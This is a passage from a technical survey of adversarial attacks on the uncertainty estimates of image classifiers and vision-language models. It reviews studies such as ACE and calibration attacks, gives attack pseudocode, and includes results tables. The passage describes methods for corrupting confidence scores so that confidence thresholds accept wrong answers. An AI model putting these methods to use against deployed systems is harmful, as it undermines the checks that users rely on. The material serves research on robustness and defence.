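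KL(π_A ‖ p̄) = Σ_c π_A(c) ln(π_A(c)/p̄(c)).

Only the term −Σ_c π_A(c) ln p̄(c) depends on the image. If π_A gives every class the same probability, this term is the uniform-target loss. If π_A gives all the probability to one class k, the term becomes −ln p̄(k), which is the stabilising attack's loss when k is the leading class.

Targets between these extremes let an attacker choose the level of uncertainty. With ten classes, a target that gives the predicted class 0.8 and splits the rest equally has an entropy of 0.94. Lowering the predicted class to 0.5 raises the entropy to 1.79, more than three quarters of the maximum, without changing the label. An attacker who knows the defender's threshold could aim just above or just below it. However, the target fixes only the average prediction across passes. The individual passes may agree or disagree, so mutual information can end up anywhere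 between zero and the target's entropy.

### Why a plain sample average is biased

For a class c drawn from the target distribution, the gradient of the KL divergence contains the ratio

E[∇p(c)] / E[p(c)],

where E is the average over all weight settings. The obvious estimate replaces both averages with sample averages, but samples in which p(c) happens to be small then inflate the result.

Suppose a random pass gives the class a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, each half the time, and the gradient is 1 in both cases. The true ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. A one-pass estimate is either 1/0.9 or 1/0.1, which averages to 5.56. The average falls to 3.78 with two passes and 2.63 with four. Averaging a million one-pass estimates would still give about 5.56. Only more passes within each estimate reduce the bias, and no finite number removes it in this example.

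Multilevel Monte Carlo removes the bias by writing the true value as a sum of corrections. In the example, the one-pass value is 5.56, going from one pass to two adds −1.78, going from two to four adds −1.14, and all further doublings together add −0.63. The total is 2. An attacker cannot compute infinitely many corrections, but can pick one at random and weight it so that the estimate is right on average:

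1. Draw a class from the target distribution.
2. Draw a level ℓ = 0, 1, 2, … with probability ω_ℓ proportional to 2^(−τℓ), and then draw M₀·2^ℓ weight settings.
3. At level 0, compute the ratio. At higher levels, compute the ratio from all the samples and subtract the average of the two ratios computed from each half.
4. Divide the result by ω_ℓ, so that rarely drawn levels count in full, and average over R such draws.
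5. Move the image along the estimated gradient and bring it back inside the budget.

Using the same samples for the full ratio and the two halves makes the corrections less noisy. The expected number of samples is finite when τ > 1. At τ = 1.5, each draw of a level needs about 2.2M₀ samples on average.

It is unclear how much this bias matters for attacks on images. Arce and colleagues confirmed on a regression problem that their estimates are unbiased, but they compared their attack with a one-step method modelled on FGSM, not with a many-step attack that uses the biased estimate. In the example, the bias changes only the size of the gradient, which does not affect a PGD step. The bias can alter the step when it affects some classes more than others, but it shrinks as the attacker uses more passes.

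### Digits and letters

Arce and colleagues tested both attacks on a classifier of MNIST digits, with letters from A to J from the notMNIST set as unfamiliar images. They raised the entropy of the digits and lowered that of the letters, and both changes made the letters less likely to rank as more uncertain than the digits. The network had only two hidden layers of ten units each, and they trained it with variational inference.

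The budget limited the Euclidean (L2) length of the whole change, not the change to each pixel. At a length of 0.5, the point attack raised the digits' entropy enough to make the network nearly useless for detecting unfamiliar images. Lowering the letters' entropy was harder, but a change of length 0.5 still nearly removed the entropy gap between letters and digits. On an even mix of letters and digits, accuracy among the most certain predictions fell sharply at every threshold.

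If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.5 is small. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, it alters each by about 0.018. Feng and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, which permits a length of up to 8.4.

Entropy was also easier to raise than to lower with the distribution attack. This attack raised entropy more than the point attack did on the digits, while the two performed about equally on the letters. The difference on the digits is probably due to the distribution attack's larger gradient on confident predictions. For two classes and a probability of 0.999, the uniform-target loss changes about 250 times faster with the raw scores than the squared distance to (0.5, 0.5) does. Arce and colleagues take steps in proportion to the gradient, so the point attack may barely change an image that the network classifies with near-certainty.

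It is less obvious why raising entropy should be easier than lowering it. One reason may be that predictive entropy is high either when the sampled networks each give uncertain predictions, as in case B, or when their predictions disagree, as in case A, while low entropy requires all of them to assign high probability to the same class. This would make lowering harder on any image. But the experiment raised entropy only on digits and lowered it only on letters, so the difference could come from the images instead of the direction of the change.

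The asymmetry may not hold for larger networks, since a network with ten units per layer is weak evidence of how easily their uncertainty can be raised or lowered. Feng and colleagues lowered the entropy of house numbers on a CIFAR-10 dropout network until the ranking was almost completely reversed, so lowering can also be easy.

The supplement to Arce and colleagues' paper extends the point attack to a deep ensemble by treating the members as draws from a Bayesian model, which required very little change to the algorithm. The supplement presents the result only as a graph, without numbers or discussion. The graph shows that the method applies to ensembles but gives little basis for comparing them with the variational network.

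All the image tests were white-box, so the evidence on attackers with less knowledge comes from regression, and it is mixed. Against a simple linear model, attackers with the wrong prior and different training data failed to raise the predictive variance at any budget. Another attack tried to raise both the mean and the variance of a small Bayesian network that predicts wine quality, and not knowing the network's architecture made little difference.

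### Towards the boundary or away from the data

A classifier's uncertainty can be high near the boundary between two classes and in regions with no training data. The uncertainty measure and the model determine which of these regions an attack reaches.

Manunza (2021), in *On the Impact of Adversarial Training on Uncertainty Estimation*, ran PGD on two uncertainty measures, variance and predictive entropy, instead of the classification loss. In a two-dimensional example with a dropout network, 15 steps that raised the entropy moved the points to the class boundary, where they stayed, while ordinary PGD moved them across it. Manunza also attacked CIFAR-10 images for 1,000 steps with no limit on the size of the perturbation. People could still recognise the objects after the entropy attack, but hardly at all after ordinary PGD.

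The result differed for DUE, which computes uncertainty with a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. Its entropy is also high in regions without training data, and the attack pushed some points there instead of towards the boundary.

Arce and colleagues found the same effect in linear regression, where their attack raised the predictive variance of a model trained on only ten points by moving most inputs away from the training data. With 1,000 points, nearly all the remaining uncertainty was random noise of constant size, which no change to the input can affect, and the attack was generally ineffective. But it did work with 1,000 points when the two input variables had a correlation of about 0.98. Such data constrain the model poorly in some directions, however many points there are. Neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, which may be one reason small changes to an image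 can raise a network's epistemic uncertainty even after training on many images.

Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations*, developed the entropy attack further to generate training images. They point out that entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so the attack should not push an image far into the wrong class, even with a large perturbation budget.

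With two classes, the definition of entropy ensures that the predicted label stays the same while entropy rises continuously. With three or more, the label can change. For example, moving from (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) to (0.34, 0.35, 0.31) raises the entropy from 1.08 to 1.10 and makes the second class the most probable. An attacker who wants to cause false alarms without changing labels must stop before the label changes or choose a target distribution that keeps the predicted class most probable.

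### Climbing uncertainty to change the label

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples*, raised dropout uncertainty to make the network predict a wrong class. They estimated the variance from 50 passes per image and followed its gradient upwards.

They compared this with attacks that raise the classification loss, and with a hybrid that raises both. They attacked only images that the networks had classified correctly. The table gives the percentage of these images that each attack caused the network to misclassify.

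| Attack | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, one step | 46.81 | 59.28 | 72.42 |
| Uncertainty, one step | 47.29 | 62.89 | 71.52 |
| Loss, many steps | 82.56 | 82.96 | 89.44 |
| Uncertainty, many steps | 76.09 | 84.83 | 86.77 |
| Uncertainty up, then down after the label changes | 65.43 | 71.71 | 82.98 |
| Loss and uncertainty together, many steps | 85.14 | 90.13 | 91.06 |

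The hybrid attack had a higher success rate than the many-step loss attack on all three datasets. The rate rose from 82.59% to 85.14% on MNIST (the paper's abstract and table differ slightly on the first figure), from 82.96% to 90.13% on FashionMNIST, and from 89.44% to 91.06% on CIFAR-10. Raising the uncertainty alone worked slightly better than raising the loss on FashionMNIST, but worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

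Uncertainty can substitute for the loss because, on the correct side of a decision boundary, a step that raises the variance usually also moves the image closer to the boundary, which raises the loss. Tuna and colleagues found that the loss and uncertainty gradients had the same sign at 693 of 784 pixels for one MNIST digit and at 639 for another. For the second digit, following the loss gradient raised the loss only to 0.285 and never changed the label, while following the uncertainty gradient raised the loss to 0.811 and changed the label. These are only two images, but they suggest that the uncertainty gradient can give a useful direction when the loss gradient works poorly.

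The hybrid's advantage may come partly from larger steps. The preprint, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), gives its update as

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇U) + α · sign(∇L)),

where U is the uncertainty with dropout switched on and L is the loss with dropout switched off. A pixel moves by 2α if the two signs agree and stays where it is if they differ. Since most signs agree, the hybrid moves most pixels twice as far per step as the loss attack does. In one example, the label changed after 11 steps with the loss attack, 13 with the uncertainty attack and 6 with the hybrid, which is about what a doubled step size alone would produce. A loss attack with steps of 2α would have been a fairer comparison.

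The CIFAR-10 budget that Tuna and colleagues give, 0.2/255, is also odd because it is a fifth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. If the figure refers to ordinary pixel values, rounding the attacked image to whole levels when saving it would probably undo the attack.

Manunza's uncertainty-raising attack stopped at the decision boundary. Another such attack can cross it if the variance peaks on the far side, which Tuna and colleagues argue may happen. For example, suppose the true class leads by 2 in one pass and trails by 2 in the other, so that the averaged prediction is tied and the variance is 0.29. If the image then moves further and the true class leads by 1.5 in one pass and trails by 3.5 in the other, the variance rises to 0.31, although the true class's averaged probability has dropped to 0.42. With two classes, predictive entropy cannot keep rising past the boundary,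 because it depends only on the averaged prediction and is highest at a tie.

The attack that reverses direction after the label changes provides some evidence for this explanation. It matches the plain uncertainty attack until the network first predicts a wrong class, and then it lowers the variance. If an image has crossed the boundary but not the peak, lowering the variance moves it back to the correct class. Judging by the success rates, this happened to about 14% of the misclassified MNIST images, 15% of those from FashionMNIST and 4% of those from CIFAR-10. PGD+ largely avoids the problem because its first stage moves most images well past the boundary.

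Without the reversal, the attack leaves images near peak uncertainty, where a dropout detector is most likely to catch them, but Tuna and colleagues did not test their images against a detector.

MC-AA estimates uncertainty, though its similar name can cause confusion with attacks that corrupt uncertainty estimates. It moves an input back and forth with FGSM and measures how much the predictions vary. *Uncertainty estimation based adversarial attack in multi-class classification* (Alarab and Prakoonwit, 2022) extends the method to several classes.

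Some images return to their original class, which also suggests a defence. In a follow-up, *Uncertainty as a Swiss army knife*, Tuna, Çatak and Eskil (2022) propose using uncertainty to reverse attacks such as DeepFool, which leave an image just beyond the boundary. They report a success rate of around 95% in the worst case, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. But by the same reasoning, if an attacker has pushed an image past the uncertainty peak, lowering its uncertainty would move it further into the wrong class.

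## Making wrong answers rank above right ones without changing any label

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) attacked the ranking of images by uncertainty. Their Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) lowers a classifier's confidence in the images it gets right and raises it in the images it gets wrong, without changing any predicted class. Raising or lowering the uncertainty of every image, by contrast, can leave the ranking intact.

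Confidence here means any score that is higher when the system is more certain, such as the softmax probability of the predicted class or the negative of the predictive entropy or variance.

### One step, halved until the label holds

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* writes ACE's goal as a constrained problem. If k is the predicted class, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

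γ · p_k(x + δ), with δ inside the budget and k still the predicted class.

For a correctly classified image γ is 1, which lowers the confidence, and for a misclassified one it is −1, which raises it. (In the earlier formula γ multiplied an uncertainty, so its sign had the opposite effect.)

ACE solves this roughly, with a single step like that of FGSM:

```
input: image x, true class y, attacked network f, proxy network g,
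       confidence score κ, budget ε

k = class that f predicts for x
d = sign of the gradient of κ(x, k), computed on g

repeat up to 15 times:
    if k = y:  x_new = x - ε * d     (right: lower the confidence)
    else:      x_new = x + ε * d     (wrong: raise the confidence)
    if f still predicts k for x_new: return x_new
    ε = ε / 2
return x                             (every step changed the label)
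```

In the white-box setting, g is the attacked network itself. In the black-box setting, g is an ensemble of other networks, and the attacker queries f only for labels, once for the original image and once per attempt, for a maximum of 16 queries. The algorithm computes the gradient only once. Galil and El-Yaniv chose the halving and the limit of 15 attempts arbitrarily, and they expect that shrinking the step more gradually would do more damage.

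Suppose a two-class system classifies five images, four of them correctly.

| Image | Prediction | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 2 | right | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 3 | right | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 4 | right | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 |

No confidence falls below 0.5, so every label stays the same and accuracy remains 80%, but the wrong answer is now the most confident one. Accepting the images from most to least confident gives error rates of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5 before the attack, and 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 after it. The AURC rises from 0.040 to 0.457, or from 40 to 457 when multiplied by 1,000, as Galil and El-Yaniv report it. A system that answers only above a confidence of 0.7 would give four answers before the attack, all of them right, and only the wrong answer after it.

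### Why tiny changes are enough

ACE lowers the model's confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, which can reverse their ranking without moving any image across a class boundary. For example, suppose that in a two-class model the true class leads by 2 in the raw scores of a correctly classified image, and the wrong class leads by 1 in those of a misclassified image. The confidences are 0.88 and 0.73. If the attacker reduces the first lead by 0.6 and increases the second by 0.6, the leads become 1.4 and 1.6 and the confidences become 0.80 and 0.83, so the wrong answer now ranks higher. The attacker would have needed a shift of more than 2 to change the first image's label.

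A partly successful attack also raises the AURC. If image 5 in the table had overtaken only image 4, the AURC would still have more than doubled, from 40 to 90.

The budgets in Galil and El-Yaniv's tests are unusually small, going down to 0.00005 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about a hundredth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Saving an image in such a file rounds away any change smaller than half a level, or about 0.002, so an attacker who has to submit a file could not use that budget. The results at 0.0005 and below apply to an attacker who can alter the pixel values after the system has read the file. Even at 0.005, rounding would undo the attack on any image where the algorithm had to halve the step two or more times.

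### Results on ImageNet

The AURC is easier to interpret next to two reference values. If a classifier's error rate is e and it ranks its answers at random, the error rate among accepted images is e at every coverage, so the AURC is e as well. In the worst ranking, all the wrong answers come first. The risk is then 1 up to a coverage of e and e/c at any higher coverage c, which averages to

e · (1 + ln(1/e)).

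The table gives Galil and El-Yaniv's results on ImageNet with these two values added. All figures are AURC × 1000.

| Classifier | Source of the gradient | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Random ranking | Worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | its own weights | 69.9 | 269 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
| ResNet-50 | ten other ResNet-50s | 69.9 | 141.9 | 436.9 | 240 | 582 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | other ResNet-50s | 63.8 | 82.7 | 279.1 | 224 | 559 |
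| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | other architectures | 63.8 | 74.6 | 182.1 | 224 | 559 |
| MobileNetV2, 30 dropout passes | ten ResNet-50s | 94.5 | 104.4 | 212.6 | 282 | 639 |

An attacker who has the weights can bring the single ResNet-50 close to the worst possible ranking with one step at ε = 0.005. The average change was only 0.0022, less than the budget, because the algorithm often had to halve the step. The same attack was equally effective on EfficientNet-B0, where almost all of the most confident 20% of answers were wrong.

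The ensemble's ranking became worse than random when the attacker used ResNet-50s, but stayed better than random when the attacker used other architectures (EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG). So hiding the weights helps less if the attacker can guess the architecture. The pattern was the same for single networks. An attack using the ten ResNet-50s reversed another ResNet-50's ranking, but at the same budget the rankings of four other architectures stayed somewhat better than random (185 to 237). Reversing those rankings required a budget of 0.05. An attacker with the ensemble's own weights reached 523.3 at 0.005, so averaging five networks did little to stop a white-box attack.

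Black-box attacks never quite reversed the ranking from MC dropout. At ε = 0.05, the AURC of MobileNetV2 with 30 dropout passes was 275, about what random ranking would give, while the same network without dropout reached 318. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that MC dropout seems somewhat more resilient than plain softmax. However, they scored the dropout network by predictive entropy and the plain one by softmax probability, so it is unclear whether the passes or the measure made the difference. Without an attack, dropout ranked the images slightly worse (94.5 against 89.7).

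A larger budget doesn't always do more harm. When the gradient came from other ResNet-50s, the five-member ensemble made slightly more errors at ε = 0.005 than at 0.05 for every coverage above 45%. This is the usual weakness of taking a single long step. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest taking many small steps instead, as PGD does. That would probably also let the attack use more of its budget.

### True labels, or a good guess

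ACE needs to know whether a prediction is right to decide whether to lower or raise the model's confidence in it. If the attacker mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, ACE lowers confidence in an error, which helps the defender. ACE also takes the true label as input in the black-box setting, so the black-box results apply to an attacker who lacks the weights but knows the correct answers.

Galil and El-Yaniv call this a weakness for large-scale attacks and suggest two ways around it. The attacker can take labels from another accurate model, or can ignore the true labels. For example, someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the confidence of every "approve" and lower that of every "reject".

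A third substitute is the attacked model's own confidence. If a model is usually right when it is confident, an attacker can treat confident answers as right and the rest as wrong. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, tested this on four models that give text answers to questions about images. They used PGD with a budget of 8/255 and required the full answer text to stay identical. They also saved each attacked image as an 8-bit file before checking it, so rounding cannot explain their results.

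The AUROC measured how well confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Without an attack, the median AUROC across seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the set of questions. An attacker with the true labels lowered the median to 0.09 or less in every case. An attacker without the labels lowered the AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46, a weaker effect but still worse than guessing. This second test covered only two of the scores, the ones with separate data available for deciding what counts as confident.

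The label-free attack works because the original confidence scores were informative. Exactly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.8 would lower it to 0.2, whereas reversing an uninformative ranking would leave its AUROC at 0.5. A better uncertainty estimate therefore gives this attacker a better substitute for the labels. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not attack any method that compares several answers from the same model, so their results don't show how well the attack works on dropout passes or ensembles of classifiers.

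The attack also harmed a system that accepts or rejects answers based on confidence. With a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images, the attack made the system accept up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. Taking the confidence from a separate, independently trained model helped only if the attacker could neither query that model nor compute its gradients.

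### Why attacking the softmax does more harm than attacking the spread

Galil and El-Yaniv compared two ways of attacking a dropout system. The direct attack follows the gradient of the dropout score that the system uses. The indirect attack switches dropout off and follows the gradient of the softmax probability from a single pass. In both cases they then ranked the images by the dropout score. The table gives AURC × 1000 for white-box attacks.

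| Network, score and passes | Softmax attack, ε = 0.0005 | Direct attack, ε = 0.0005 | Softmax attack, ε = 0.005 | Direct attack, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, variance, 10 | 370.6 | 322.3 | 624.3 | 453.2 |
| VGG16, variance, 10 | 361.6 | 297.1 | 565.9 | 414.5 |
| MobileNetV2, entropy, 10 | 342.7 | 321.9 | 625.6 | 587.9 |
| MobileNetV2, entropy, 30 | 343.2 | 323.1 | 622.9 | 587.6 |
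| VGG16, entropy, 10 | 332.8 | 308.4 | 408 | 521.2 |
| VGG16, entropy, 30 | 333.7 | 312.8 | 502.9 | 433.9 |

The softmax attack did more harm in every comparison but one. With variance as the score, it brought MobileNetV2 to 624.3, close to the worst possible value of about 641, while the direct attack reached only 453.2. Galil and El-Yaniv speculate that the softmax gives the attacker a direct "handle" on the prediction's margin (its distance from the class boundary) that other scores may not give.

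If this explanation is right, the direct attack should fall furthest behind the softmax attack when its target is least closely tied to the margin. This happened on MobileNetV2, where the gap at ε = 0.005 with ten passes was 38 points for entropy, which follows the margin fairly well, and 171 points for variance. The softmax attack shifts the margin in all the passes together, which is easier than changing how the passes differ, and this shift also changes the variance.

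The log loss, the average of −ln p(y), becomes very large only when the true class gets almost no probability, which happens when a wrong answer is nearly certain. On MobileNetV2, the softmax attack raised it from 1.15 to 3.77, while the variance attack raised it only to 2.07. The variance attack evidently left wrong answers much less certain than the softmax attack did. This fits the weakness of Ledda and colleagues' minimum-variance attack, whose objective cannot improve once the passes agree, even if their predictions have low confidence.

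The size of the changes may explain part of the gap. The variance attack altered MobileNetV2's images by 0.0015 on average and the softmax attack by 0.0019, presumably because raising the variance of correct predictions changed more labels and forced more halving. Linear interpolation between the softmax attack's results at its two budgets gives an AURC of about 550 for a change of 0.0015, still almost 100 points above the variance attack's. Size therefore probably accounts for less than half of the difference.

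Noise from random masks is another possible cause, because the direct attack estimates its gradient from a few passes, while the softmax attack uses no masks. Galil and El-Yaniv tested both kinds of attack on SelectiveNet, whose score involves no random masks. It has an extra output, the selector, trained to decide which images to reject. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 inside, attacking the selector raised the error rate among accepted images from 0.12% to 7.47%, and attacking the softmax raised it to 7.96%. So the softmax can be the better target even without mask noise, though only slightly in this case. The noise may matter more for variance, whose gradient depends on small differences between passes. Repeating the variance attack with many more passes per gradient would test this.

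For a small enough step, the direct attack should do better, because the gradient of a score is the direction in which that score changes fastest. It did better by one or two points in the entropy tests at ε = 0.00005. The advantage of the softmax therefore comes from further away from the original image, where the first gradient of the entropy or variance is a less accurate direction to follow.

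VGG16 with entropy and ten passes is the exception, but the measurements there look unstable.

 

The softmax attack does not depend on the number of passes. Its log loss was almost the same with 30 passes and with 10 (3.73 and 3.78), but its AURC differed widely (502.9 and 408). The direct attack's AURC changed by a similar amount in the opposite direction. Neither the margin nor the noise explains such large differences.

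Tests of a defence should attack the plain softmax as well as the reported measure, because attacking only the reported measure can make dropout variance look more robust than it is. Galil and El-Yaniv's variance tests attacked epistemic uncertainty two years before Ledda and colleagues' 2023 paper, although *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* credits only the later paper with exploring epistemic uncertainty under attack.

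### Calibration attacks

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo also keep every label, but they aim at calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. They measure the damage mainly by the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into 15 bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions:

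ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|.

Their four attacks have different goals:

- The under-confidence attack shrinks the lead of the predicted class k over its closest rival, p_k − max_{j≠k} p_j.
- The over-confidence attack minimises 1 − p_k.
- The maximum miscalibration attack uses the over-confidence attack on wrong predictions and the under-confidence attack on right ones, as ACE does.
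- The random confidence attack draws a target between 1/K and 1 for each image, where K is the number of classes, and raises or lowers the confidence towards it.

Poor calibration and poor ranking are different kinds of damage. The table shows the four attacks applied to the five earlier images, with a threshold of 0.7.

| Attack | Right answers | Wrong answer | Accepted | AURC × 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
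| None | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 | 0.60 | four right | 40 |
| Under-confidence | 0.65, 0.62, 0.60, 0.56 | 0.52 | none | 40 |
| Over-confidence | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.90 | all five | 40 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.68, 0.66, 0.63, 0.58 | 0.85 | one wrong | 457 |
| Random confidence | random | random | varies | 200 on average |

The under-confidence and over-confidence attacks defeat the threshold here but don't change the ranking, so a defender who knew about the attack could repair the scores by rescaling them. Rescaling doesn't work after the maximum miscalibration attack because, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains, recalibrating with an increasing function preserves the order of the scores and so cannot correct a ranking error.

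An attacker maximizes ECE by lowering the confidence of right answers to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and raising that of wrong answers to 1. For a classifier with accuracy q, the theoretical maximum is therefore q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K. For a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, that is 0.991.

The main black-box experiments used Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it helps the attack. Obadinma and colleagues added the condition that the label stay the same. Unlike ACE, the method needs no substitute network, but the attacked system has to return probabilities as well as labels. The budget was 0.05, ten times the one at which ACE nearly reversed ResNet-50's ranking, and each attack ran for at most 1,000 iterations. The table gives the results on CIFAR-100 for the ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer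 (ViT), which uses attention instead of convolutions.

| Attack | ResNet-50, ECE | ResNet-50, average confidence | ViT, ECE | ViT, average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | 0.064 | 0.882 |
| Under-confidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 0.572 | 0.404 |
| Over-confidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 0.043 | 0.974 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 0.616 | 0.431 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.549 | 0.471 |

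The maximum miscalibration attack needed only about 73 queries per image on average for the ResNet-50. The over-confidence attack improved the ViT's calibration because the network had been underconfident, with 93.5% accuracy but an average confidence of 88.2%. The attack is still harmful because it also raises confidence in the few wrong answers, which a confidence threshold is meant to catch. ECE gives those answers little weight when the classifier is accurate.

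Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For ResNet-50 predictions that started at about 80% confidence, lowering it by ten points took 6.5 queries on average, and raising it by ten points took 9.8. Much of this difference may arise because the softmax compresses high probabilities. For the ViT, the same changes took 8.8 and 55.8 queries, a gap too wide for compression to explain. The overall pattern agrees with Arce and colleagues' finding that entropy was easier to raise than to lower.

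The white-box version used ten steps of PGD at the same budget and was often weaker than the black-box one. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50, the maximum miscalibration attack reached an ECE of only 0.187. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so this figure reflects a poorly adapted attack and is little evidence of the network's robustness. To avoid changing labels, Obadinma and colleagues discarded a random part of each update, at a rate of 0.95 for the under-confidence attack. They call this dropout, but it acts on the perturbation and is unrelated to MC dropout.

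Existing detectors detected these attacks less reliably than ordinary ones. SpectralDefense, which examines the frequencies in a network's internal features, separated ordinary Square Attack images from clean ones perfectly on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC was 0.705 for the under-confidence version and 0.523, barely better than guessing, for the over-confidence version. But on traffic signs, it scored at least 0.948 against the white-box versions.

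Obadinma and colleagues tested only one ensemble, an average of one ResNet-50 and one ViT, using under-confidence images made for the ViT alone. The ensemble's average confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.708 with Square Attack and to 0.637 with PGD, and they conclude from this that an ensemble does not fully protect against calibration attacks. They did not test MC dropout or report how the attacks changed the ranking of right and wrong answers.

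Under the PGD attack, the ensemble's ECE was only 0.048. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence, so the ensemble's accuracy must have been below 69%, compared with at least 89% before the attack. The transferred images had changed many of the ensemble's predicted labels as well as its confidence, so monitoring accuracy would have revealed the attack.

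## Whether more passes or more members help

An attack on an ensemble or a dropout network has to work on many predictions, so averaging more predictions might make the attack harder. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about ensembles. Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles resist ACE, their attack on the ranking of right and wrong answers, better than a single network does, and that larger ensembles resist it even better. Ledda and colleagues lowered uncertainty while keeping the predicted class, and were surprised to find that ensembles were the least robust method they tested.

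### From one network to ten

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, using the networks' weights. The table gives AURC × 1000. The last column, calculated from each system's error rate, shows what the value would be if every wrong answer ranked above every right one.

| Networks | No attack | ε = 0.00005 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
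| 1 | 69.9 | 86.1 | 269 | 555.4 | 582 |
| 3 | 65.3 | 74.4 | 176.9 | 533.4 | 565 |
| 5 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 154.8 | 523.3 | 559 |
| 10 | 63 | 68.8 | 133.7 | 510.5 | 556 |

At ε = 0.0005, the attack raised the AURC by 199 points for a single network and by 71 for an ensemble of ten. At ε = 0.005, the ensemble's advantage nearly vanished, as the AURC rose by 486 points for the single network and 448 for the ensemble. More than half of the remaining 45-point gap in AURC arises because the ensemble makes fewer errors, which lowers its worst possible AURC.

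The ensembles kept their predicted labels under larger changes to the images. ACE halves its step whenever the step would change the label, and it did this less often with more members. At the largest budget, the average change was 0.0033 for ten networks and 0.0022 for a single network.

A simple calculation, which is not in the study, gives a similar pattern. Suppose the members' gradients are equally long and perpendicular to each other, so that a small step against one member does not affect the others. The gradient of the average of M members is then 1/√M as long as a single member's. A small step would have 58% of its single-network effect on an ensemble of three members, 45% on five and 32% on ten. At both of the smaller budgets, the actual rises in AURC were 56%, 46% and 36% of the single network's. AURC does not measure the shift in confidence directly, so the close match may be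 partly luck.

By the same calculation, an attacker regains the full effect against an ensemble of M members by changing the image √M times as much, which is only 3.2 times for ten members. Galil and El-Yaniv's largest attack budget was ten times the one at which the ensemble looked strong.

### Why separately trained networks fail together

In practice, the members' gradients are partly aligned. If every pair has a cosine of c, the gradient of the average has a relative length of

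√((1 + (M − 1)c) / M),

which never falls below √c, however many members the defender adds. With c = 0.2, ten members reduce the effect of a small step to 53%, and a thousand reduce it only to 45%.

Attacks that transfer between networks are evidence of this overlap. In Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box tests, changes computed on other ResNet-50s also damaged a five-member ensemble's ranking, but changes computed on other architectures did less harm.

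Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) argue in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* that networks with different random starts come to rely on much the same input features. Training reduces the error by the steepest route, so every network first learns the features that correlate most strongly with the labels. An attack that alters those features therefore affects all the networks. In an MNIST test described in the paper's appendix, they traced each member's prediction back to the pixels it depended on. The members' pixel maps had much in common, especially for familiar digits.

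### Explaining the conflict

The two findings are partly compatible because the studies used different comparisons. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with a single network, while Ledda and colleagues compared them mainly with MC dropout. An ensemble could be more robust than a single network but less robust than MC dropout.

Given Galil and El-Yaniv's dropout results, that is unlikely to be the whole answer. At ε = 0.0005, running 30 dropout passes reduced the rise in AURC by 14% on MobileNetV2 and 12% on VGG16, compared with the same networks without dropout. An ensemble of three members reduced it by 44%. The dropout and ensemble tests used different architectures and confidence scores, but the gap is wide. The studies' results therefore still seem to conflict on whether ensembles or dropout resist attacks better.

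Perturbation size probably explains why Ledda and colleagues saw no benefit from ensembles. Their smallest budget was 1/255, or about 0.004, close to the point where the advantage of ensembles disappears in the ACE results. Their attack also took 150 steps, while ACE takes one. But this does not explain why the ensemble did worse than dropout.

The measures differ too. Ledda and colleagues' main test tracked average uncertainty, which can fall sharply without changing the ranking that AURC measures. However, their test with unfamiliar images did measure ranking. The ensemble failed that test as well, and networks trained with dropout were the most robust.

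The effect of the data set is harder to isolate. Ledda and colleagues used CIFAR-10, on which Galil and El-Yaniv attacked only single networks. In those attacks, the AURC of a ResNet-18 rose only from 6.5 to 16.1, out of a possible 200, at ε = 0.0005, but reached 175 at ε = 0.005. If ACE needs a larger budget on CIFAR-10, an ensemble's advantage might also last to larger budgets there, which would make Ledda and colleagues' result more puzzling.

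Different starting levels of variance cannot explain why the ensemble did worse than networks trained with dropout, since the two started at comparable levels.

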